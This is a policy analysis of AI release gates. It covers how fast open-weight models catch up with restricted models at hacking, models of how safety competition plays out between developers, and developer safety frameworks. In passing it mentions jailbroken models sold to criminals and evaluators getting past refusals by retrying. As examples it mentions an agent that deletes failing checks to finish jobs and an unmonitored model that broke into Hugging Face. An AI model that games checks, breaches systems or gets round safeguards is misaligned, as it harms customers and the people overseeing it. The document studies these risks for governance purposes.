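Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground sellers offer criminals customized models, hacking services that run on AI, and "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards no longer work.

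Open models now have a large share of some markets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so these figures are weak evidence about people who simply open ChatGPT.

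Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also surveyed developers. More of them used open models than closed ones (79% against 71%), but open models made it into finished products 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames a shortage of good tools for running them. This slows displacement slightly, because a legitimate company that loses access to a closed model may need time to get an open one working properly.

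### Models on sale in one market but not in another

Companies sometimes hold a model back in one place and release it elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

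GovAI, an AI policy research organization, searched public sources for the most likely cause of each delay. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data, and models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language.

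Regulation can delay a model's release in one market for months while customers elsewhere use it. Even during the delay, the model may be available in that market by another route. The Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days late, when the model was the highest-ranking in the world, but European developers could build products on the model from the same day as American developers.

The study is much weaker evidence about safety gates. Data protection authorities were not testing whether a model could hack or deceive, and a company with legal doubts about its training data faces a different problem from one whose model has failed such a test. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

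The data also can't show whether developers move abroad to escape a rule, because all four companies are American firms that sell in Europe and can delay a launch there without relocating. A list of releases leaves out any model that failed its developer's own tests and never came out anywhere, even though that is the case in which a gate has worked best.

The pattern had changed by 2026. In the first five months of the year, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. Developers instead limited some models to selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation, citing the export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline in June.

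### How long open models take to catch up

The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It is the most useful of these delays to measure, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to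 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested only two recent models. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag closed ones on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open model, he counted the days from when a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, was 64 days behind.

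| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka | General index | Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Raschka | General index | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
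| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |

Raschka's figures do not show the steady narrowing that AISI found. Kimi K3.1 Pro was hardly closer to the leading closed models in November 2026 than Llama 3.1 405B had been in 2024, and the open models in between were further behind. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it is shortest when a new open model comes out and then grows until the next one. By December 3, no stronger open model was available, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

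Both methods measure the lag from when a closed model goes on public sale, or at least from when its developer announces it. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For a gate, the lag should start on the day the developer could have released the model and decided not to. That makes it longer than any of these figures, but only the developer knows by how much.

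### Mythos Preview and Kimi K3

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on April 7, and Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 111 days later. Shortly before that deadline, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network where Mythos Preview's results had drawn attention.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, July | Leading US models, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network attacks | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |
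| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 17 | 28.5 |

In the narrowest sense, Kimi K3, a downloadable model, matched a feat that no model had managed before Mythos Preview, less than four months after Mythos Preview did it. With ten attempts each, the two models' completion rates are not clearly different. The 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 45% for Kimi K3 and from about 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview.

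The average number of steps is more informative because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI had recorded for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. By that measure, Kimi K3 was more than five months behind the closed models and had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each known vulnerability into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for the stages it reaches. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%. The leading models achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.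 If the tasks are a fair sample, the $3/n$ rule puts Kimi K3's true success rate on this outcome below about 7%.

Whether the withheld ability had reached users by another route by the end of July depends on which ability is meant. People who downloaded Kimi K3 would have a model that could occasionally take over a small, poorly defended network once someone had given it a way in, but could not reliably build the most serious kind of exploit.

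Occasional success may be enough for some attackers. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts would work less well against a real company, however, because each failure would give it a warning. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Why some abilities take longer to spread

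How soon users can get Mythos Preview's abilities elsewhere depends partly on the ability, because some were newer than others. Epoch AI distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. The index that puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend consists mostly of exploit tests, and the evidence of a leap in finding vulnerabilities is weaker.

Companies recorded far more serious vulnerabilities after they got access to Mythos Preview. Across 21 notable organizations, the number in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability that earlier AI tools had missed. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several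 of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but AISLE's report suggests that restricting Mythos Preview withheld less of the ability to find vulnerabilities than of the ability to write exploits.

Small differences in reliability also matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete the attack about 19% of the time. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 3% of the time. An open model that is slightly less reliable than a closed one can therefore match it on short tasks but succeed far less often on long ones. This may be why AISI measured a longer lag on simulated networks. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking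 skill or lost track of a long plan.

Jack Clark gives a more general explanation in *Import AI 465*. He thinks open models can look very strong but generalize less well than closed ones, and he suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of its competitors. If he is right, a general index like Raschka's will tend to understate how far behind open models are on unusual tasks.

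The delay also depends on the size of the jump. AISI calculated open models' lag using closed models released before Mythos Preview, and it warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps. As a rough guess, if open models keep improving at the old pace, 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to match a model seven months ahead of that trend. For Mythos Preview, that means some time between March and June 2027. Kimi K3's one complete attack suggests that parts of the ability will arrive sooner.

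Closed models have meanwhile improved, so open models have more to catch up with. AISI reported on December 1 that two models had solved its hardest simulated network, in which nobody had planted a flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### What attackers were using by November

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency blamed the wide availability of automated hacking tools, which were meant for testing an organization's own defences but which attackers were combining with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers increasingly delegating the work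 to machines.

Resellers also provide a way around a gate by selling access to models, including closed ones, to customers the developer never agreed to serve. A gate that releases a model only to approved users depends on the developer being able to tell who is really using an account.

The NCSC's account is the best evidence that attackers use these routes, but it does not show that they had acquired what Anthropic withheld in April. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. The attackers had gained speed, persistence and low cost. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now.

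The low cost is easy to see in AISI's tests. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with the closed model would buy about 71 with the open one. DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the network. On tasks that both models always solved, however, the closed one cost $12.50 per task and the open one $0.28. (DeepSeek raised its output prices in August, by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, which would still leave it much cheaper.)

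A gate for the newest and most capable models does not stop attacks like these, because they use abilities that developers released long ago. In the autumn, people became able to apply those abilities more cheaply and persistently. The rise began within weeks of the date Kimi K3's weights were due, but the NCSC did not link it to any particular model.

### From months of delay to displacement

A simple assumption turns a lag into a rough value of $r$. Suppose a gate blocks a design that people would otherwise have used for $T$ months. An equivalent appears elsewhere after $L$ months and takes over all of the remaining use. The gate has then prevented a fraction $L/T$ of the use, so

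$$r = 1 - \frac{L}{T}.$$

If people would have used the design for a year, AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months gives a displacement $r$ of 0.67 to 0.42. In the worked example, harmful variants declined when $r$ was below about 0.64, so they would decline across nearly all of that range. If people would have used the design for two years, $r$ is 0.83 to 0.71, and harmful variants spread. With a lag of 64 days, $r$ stays below the threshold only if people would have stopped using the design within about six months.

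A fixed delay is therefore more useful when developers replace their models faster, and most designs now have short lives. But an old ability can stay useful to attackers for years, as the NCSC's report shows. In that case, a few months' delay prevents only a small part of the harm, apart from whatever defenders fix in the meantime.

The formula could be wrong in either direction. Some users will never switch to the substitute, particularly if it is harder to run or has good safeguards, which lowers $r$. But if the substitute is much cheaper, it may attract more use than the blocked design would have had.

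The measured lags all concern abilities. Nobody seems to have measured how soon a harmful tendency reappears after one developer has blocked it. That lag could be far shorter, because a company can produce a harmful tendency by accident, whereas matching Mythos Preview requires doing difficult research or copying someone who has. For example, a company might end up with an agent that deletes failing checks if it rewards the agent for finished jobs without looking closely at how it finished them.

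## Do developers who wait lose ground to those who do not?

A gate delays harmless agents as well as harmful ones, and developers who submit to it bear the cost of the delay while their rivals keep selling. In the worked example where half of the blocked variants came back, harmful variants began to spread once the gate's burdens cut more than 10% of safe developers' deployment per round. Whether real gates come near that figure depends on compliance costs and how much of them customers and courts offset.

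### What compliance costs

Running the tests is cheap. One long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Getting the best performance out of a model costs more. Anthropic's early rules called for using 1% of compute on elicitation, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff time is also limited. The company used to require a full reassessment after three months of improvements to a model, but extended the interval to six months because the shorter one led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

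Monitoring is far more expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now runs classifiers on every token (roughly, a word fragment) that its most capable models process in certain kinds of training and use. The classifiers should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add about 20% to the computing bill. A company with a fixed number of chips could then do only $1/1.2$, or 83%, of the work it did before, which is a serious handicap if its competitors don't monitor.

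OpenAI's own gate has also delayed its development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

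Delays to sales have been shorter. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June. The federal review can take up to 30 days, and its reported limits on staff access would delay research as well as sales.

Safeguards also remove features. The filter that let Fable 5 return to the market blocks some harmless coding requests, which matters most to security professionals with good reasons to ask for exploits.

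Lost customers are the hardest cost of a delay for outsiders to see. A developer that goes nineteen days without sales loses about 5% of a year's revenue if all its customers come back afterwards. If one in ten moves to a rival and stays there, the first-year loss is closer to 15%, and the developer keeps losing revenue in the second year. A short delay can therefore be expensive if switching back is a nuisance, but it costs almost nothing if customers would have waited anyway.

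### A month's review against a few months' lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put rough numbers on the leads at stake. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Taking "a few months" as three, the delays now under discussion use up these shares of a developer's lead:

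| Delay | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research) | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 30 days (longest federal review) | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run) | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 90 days (longest initial wait that Amodei proposes for all frontier companies) | 99% | 49% | 25% |

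On these figures, a 30-day review threatens an American company's position against its American rivals much more than against Chinese ones. That weakens the usual argument that a review would hand the lead to China, but it makes it very important that the review cover all the leading American companies. If they all wait 30 days, none of them gains on the others.

The table also overstates most of these losses because it counts every day of delay as a day of lost progress. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it can keep working on the next one. It falls behind technically only if the delay interrupts something that later work depends on.

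### What Anthropic's six weeks cost

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei, the company's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

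The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

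The group expects Anthropic's other promise to slow progress much more. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. If the wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect is larger because the wait recurs with every new model and slows each one's contribution to building the next, while the pretraining delay happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

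All these results come from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. But if the 2-to-3-day figure is even roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little of its technical lead, and for the same reason the world gained very little time. Anthropic did gain six weeks to work on security and alignment before training a more powerful model, which could be quite valuable even if overall AI progress was barely delayed.

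Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Outsiders can't easily settle this, which is a problem for any voluntary pause because rivals will not match a delay they can't verify.

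Others thought the sacrifice was far too small. Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day wait left him nearly speechless. Lifland's group wants a slowdown of many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, likewise says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

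### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure formally. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everybody gets nothing.

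The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values winning safely at 1 and a rival's safe win at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. At $e = 1$, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $a$, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under $a - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $a - \Delta$ to the follower, and losing is worth $(1-e)a$. It will therefore try to overtake whenever

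$$a - \Delta > (1-e)a, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can take at most a fraction $\Delta/e$ of full precautions, capped at 1, and still win. If full precautions take three months and the leader is one month ahead, $\Delta$ is one-third. With total enmity ($e = 1$), the leader then takes a third of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is two in three. At $e = 0.5$, the chance falls to one in three. A leader who is three months ahead can take every precaution and still win.

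Adding teams can increase the danger because it narrows the gap between the best two. If skills are spread evenly at random over some range, the expected gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's skill. A team that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead, but it might not do so if it didn't know how close the rival was. Public leaderboards could have this effect, although any agreement to slow down would also need some shared measure of progress.

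The model assumes a single race with a single prize, which may be how some people in the industry think about superintelligence. In the market for bug-repair agents, however, the second-best product still earns money, and a company that launches a month late can sell its agent to new customers for years.

### When careless developers multiply

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models which behavior spreads when developers copy what has worked for others. In every round of a race, careful developers take precautions and careless ones skip them, which makes the careless ones $v$ times as fast. With probability $p$, a careless developer suffers a disaster and loses its winnings.

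In the simplest version, the prize is so large and so near that nothing else matters. Payoffs are measured per round, so finishing early raises a developer's payoff, and the prize is worth 1 per round at the careful pace. Two equally fast developers each get half the prize on average.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Careless | $(1-p)v$ | $(1-p)v/2$ |

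Developers are collectively better off careful if $1/2$ exceeds $(1-p)v/2$, which requires $p > 1 - 1/v$. But careful behavior spreads by imitation only if it does better against an even mix of rivals. That means its row in the table must have the larger total, which requires

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}.$$

If careless developers are 25% faster, the two risk thresholds are 20% and 73%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though every developer would be better off if all were careful, so a regulator could help. Above 73%, careless developers ruin themselves too often for anyone to copy them. Below 20%, for developers as a group, speed is worth the risk, and Han and his co-authors regard sanctions in that range as over-regulation.

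That last conclusion depends on who bears the harm. In this model, the careless developer loses its own winnings in a disaster, and no outsider gets hurt. Regulating a developer with a 5% chance of helping somebody release a pathogen would therefore look excessive, which is plainly wrong for society as a whole.

In the model, sanctions slow careless developers down. At a 50% risk, careful behavior takes over only if their speed, $v$, falls below two-thirds, so a regulator would have to cut it nearly in half from 1.25. In a 2021 follow-up, the same four researchers compared punishing careless developers with rewarding careful ones. Punishment could reduce innovation where the risk was low. In several scenarios, rewards sped up careful developers without that drawback.

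These sanctions are fully effective only if the regulator can reach every developer. If a careless developer in another country keeps its speed of 1.25, domestic developers subject to the sanctions lose to it whether they are careful or not. The sanctions still remove any reason for domestic developers to be careless when competing with one another.

### Clauses about competitors

The large developers account for this problem in their own gates. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting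 the framework.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is broader and sets fewer conditions. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and warns that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. The original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would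 set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's clauses can also raise its standards. They mostly apply to models able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically:

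- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

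The first of these is close to the leader's best strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is to use the lead for safety work and stop when the lead runs out. No clause covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the model predicts the most danger, so Anthropic keeps its discretion there. It would "strongly consider" pausing, and it sometimes does, as its November delay shows. If it goes ahead in a dangerous situation mainly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

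Clauses that permit weaker safeguards give a developer outside the gate some influence over the threshold inside it. In the worked example where half of the blocked variants came back, the gate removed 28% of harmful variants per round, above the 20% it needed. If one careless release from outside the gate leads the covered developers to relax their tests until they catch only half of harmful variants instead of 80%, the gate removes only 17.5% and harmful variants spread, even though coverage hasn't changed. OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but it can satisfy the rule by being only slightly more protective than that developer.

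The argument behind these clauses is sound for dangerous capabilities but not for harmful propensities. An attacker needs only one source for a capability, so if anyone can download a model that writes working exploits, refusing to sell an equally capable one protects hardly anybody. In the equations, displacement is then 1, and the gate removes no harm at any threshold. But an agent that cheats harms its own customers even if a rival's agent also cheats. A sensible clause would let developers relax their dangerous-capability thresholds when an equally capable model is freely available, but not their propensity thresholds.

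Developers' confidence in themselves is a weaker reason not to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's position with illustrative numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The conclusion follows from those numbers, but every leading company could assign itself the higher one. If they all did, none would stop, even though most of them would have to be wrong.

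Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, since Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) suggests why trust matters. It models developers who can choose whether to pledge to act safely and who face a penalty if they break a pledge. This combination produced good outcomes in every short-race scenario considered. But the result depends on the penalty, and a company that can rewrite its pledge whenever competition increases loses little beyond some reputation.

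### Restraint by a developer outside the gate

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is evidence that developers beyond the reach of Western gates are sometimes cautious anyway. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, the Chinese company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and practice environments while trying to preserve its general programming skill. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

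The reduction is modest. The previous model scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new model scored 48 points higher and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the filtering, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. Users would probably find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to remove a trained refusal, but anyone with the weights and suitable data can try.

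Moonshot's motives may have been mixed. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Moonshot may have expected these rules and complied early. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts the decision in the context of growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

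Moonshot said it aims not to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability. This is a competitor clause too, because the level Moonshot considers acceptable rises whenever another company releases a more capable model. Restraint by the leading closed developers may therefore slow open models both by giving their developers less to copy and by keeping down the level Moonshot accepts.

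### Whether caution can pay

Amodei thinks competition can also reward safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to adopt it. His best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

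This account of Anthropic's strategy comes from its own chief executive, who concedes that the race to the bottom is also very real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in. His larger objection is that a company has to stay near the frontier to influence others, so Anthropic speeds up the race for capability in order to lead the one for safety.

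Business customers have shown some willingness to buy from a cautious company. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models and OpenAI had 25%. It also found that buyers chose models mainly for performance. This suggests that a reputation for caution didn't drive customers away, but not that it attracted them.

Customers may pay for an agent that doesn't delete failing checks, because the broken software would be their own. They gain nothing when a model can't help with a biological weapon, since the victims would be other people, and they may resent the filters.

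Liability could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they comply with AI legislation. But he doesn't think liability is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees with both points. A court can award damages only when somebody traces the harm to a developer within its jurisdiction, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

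Insurers could reward caution sooner by charging less to cover agents that have passed good tests. To do this, they would have to price each agent's risk separately. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies. Under a blanket exclusion, careful developers would get no better terms than careless ones.

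Users' judgment of regulators may also matter. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modeled users, developers and regulators who all adapt to one another. Developers became trustworthy when regulation was not too expensive and users trusted AI only if its regulators had a good record. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with language models making the choices. The language models chose to trust less often than the equations predicted, and making trust conditional sometimes undermined cooperation.

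The clearest commercial case for caution is that skipping a precaution may save a developer time only until its first serious incident. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Within weeks OpenAI was pausing training and taking on the 20% overhead anyway, whereas Anthropic chose its own delay and could plan for it.

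Even a small reward could change the outcome for a population of agents. In the example where 70% of blocked variants came back, the gate removed 16.8% of harmful variants per round, short of the 20% required. If buyers' preference for tested agents made safe deployment grow 5% faster, the requirement would fall to 16%, and harmful variants would slowly decline.

### Smaller laboratories and secret rules

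The secret federal framework may already give participating companies an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the rules will entrench closed models as "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

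Some observers expect the exclusion of open-weight models to help companies that are trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles. This is plausible for a start-up selling to programmers, which gains from launching a month earlier. But a start-up selling to banks or hospitals may lose contracts because it has no official review to show them.

The complaint is partly self-interested, but the flaw is real. The government publishes neither the criteria nor the results, so customers can learn at most that a company took part. A large developer whose agent barely satisfied the reviewers would get the same commercial benefit as one whose agent did very well, and a small developer whose agent was safer than both would get none.

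## Can a gate with gaps do more harm than good?

The calculations so far count every harmful variant equally, wherever people use it. On that assumption, blocking harmful variants can't increase total harm, because displacement can't put more of them back into use than the gate blocked. But a blocked agent may do more damage with its new deployer than with the original one, and a gate can then leave people worse off than no gate would.

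### When displaced agents do more damage

Suppose a displaced deployment does $q$ times the harm of the deployment the gate prevented, and there are 100 attempts to release harmful variants, each of which would do one unit of harm without a gate. With coverage of 0.7 and detection of 0.8, the gate blocks 56 and the other 44 go ahead. If 30% of the blocked variants return as displaced deployments, that adds 16.8. At $q = 2$ these do 33.6 units of harm, and the total is about 78 instead of 100. At $q = 4$ they do 67.2 units, and the total is about 111.

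In general, harm relative to no gate is

$$H = 1 - cd + cdrq,$$

which exceeds 1 whenever $rq > 1$.

Coverage and detection affect how much the gate changes total harm, but not whether it raises or lowers it. If $rq$ is above 1, better tests increase total harm. In the example with $q = 4$, perfect detection would raise it from 1.11 to 1.14.

The break-even value of $q$ is $1/r$, or about 3.3 when 30% of blocked variants return and 2 when half do. The lag in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured gave a displacement of 0.42 to 0.67 for a design that people would have used for a year, which puts the break-even $q$ between 1.5 and 2.4.

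The extra harm might be temporary. If displaced variants and their successors face the gate again in the next round, harmful variants become scarcer, and at $q = 4$ total harm falls to 0.68 of the no-gate level in the second round. If displaced variants stay outside the gate permanently, harm rises to 1.16 times that level in the second round and eventually approaches $rq$, or 1.2 times. Models that people download and keep are closer to the second case.

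### What could be known about $q$

People who switch from a monitored service to a downloaded model escape the filters and bans, which raises $q$. The model may still refuse some requests, but AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

The open model GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than the closed Claude Opus 4.6, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore complete about two and a half times as many tasks with the open model, which might be enough to pass the break-even point even if both models had the same safeguards.

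Safeguards can make a larger difference. In Anthropic's coding test, extra safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 57% to 13%, so a deployer without them would suffer more than four times as many successful attacks. This is one kind of harm in one product, but it shows that a $q$ of 4 is plausible.

Other differences lower $q$. The substitute may be less capable, as Kimi K3 was at writing serious exploits, or so hard to run that few people use it. For a harmful propensity, $q$ may also be close to 1. For example, the bug-repair agent deletes failing checks at the same rate whoever sells it, although a small vendor might take longer to notice.

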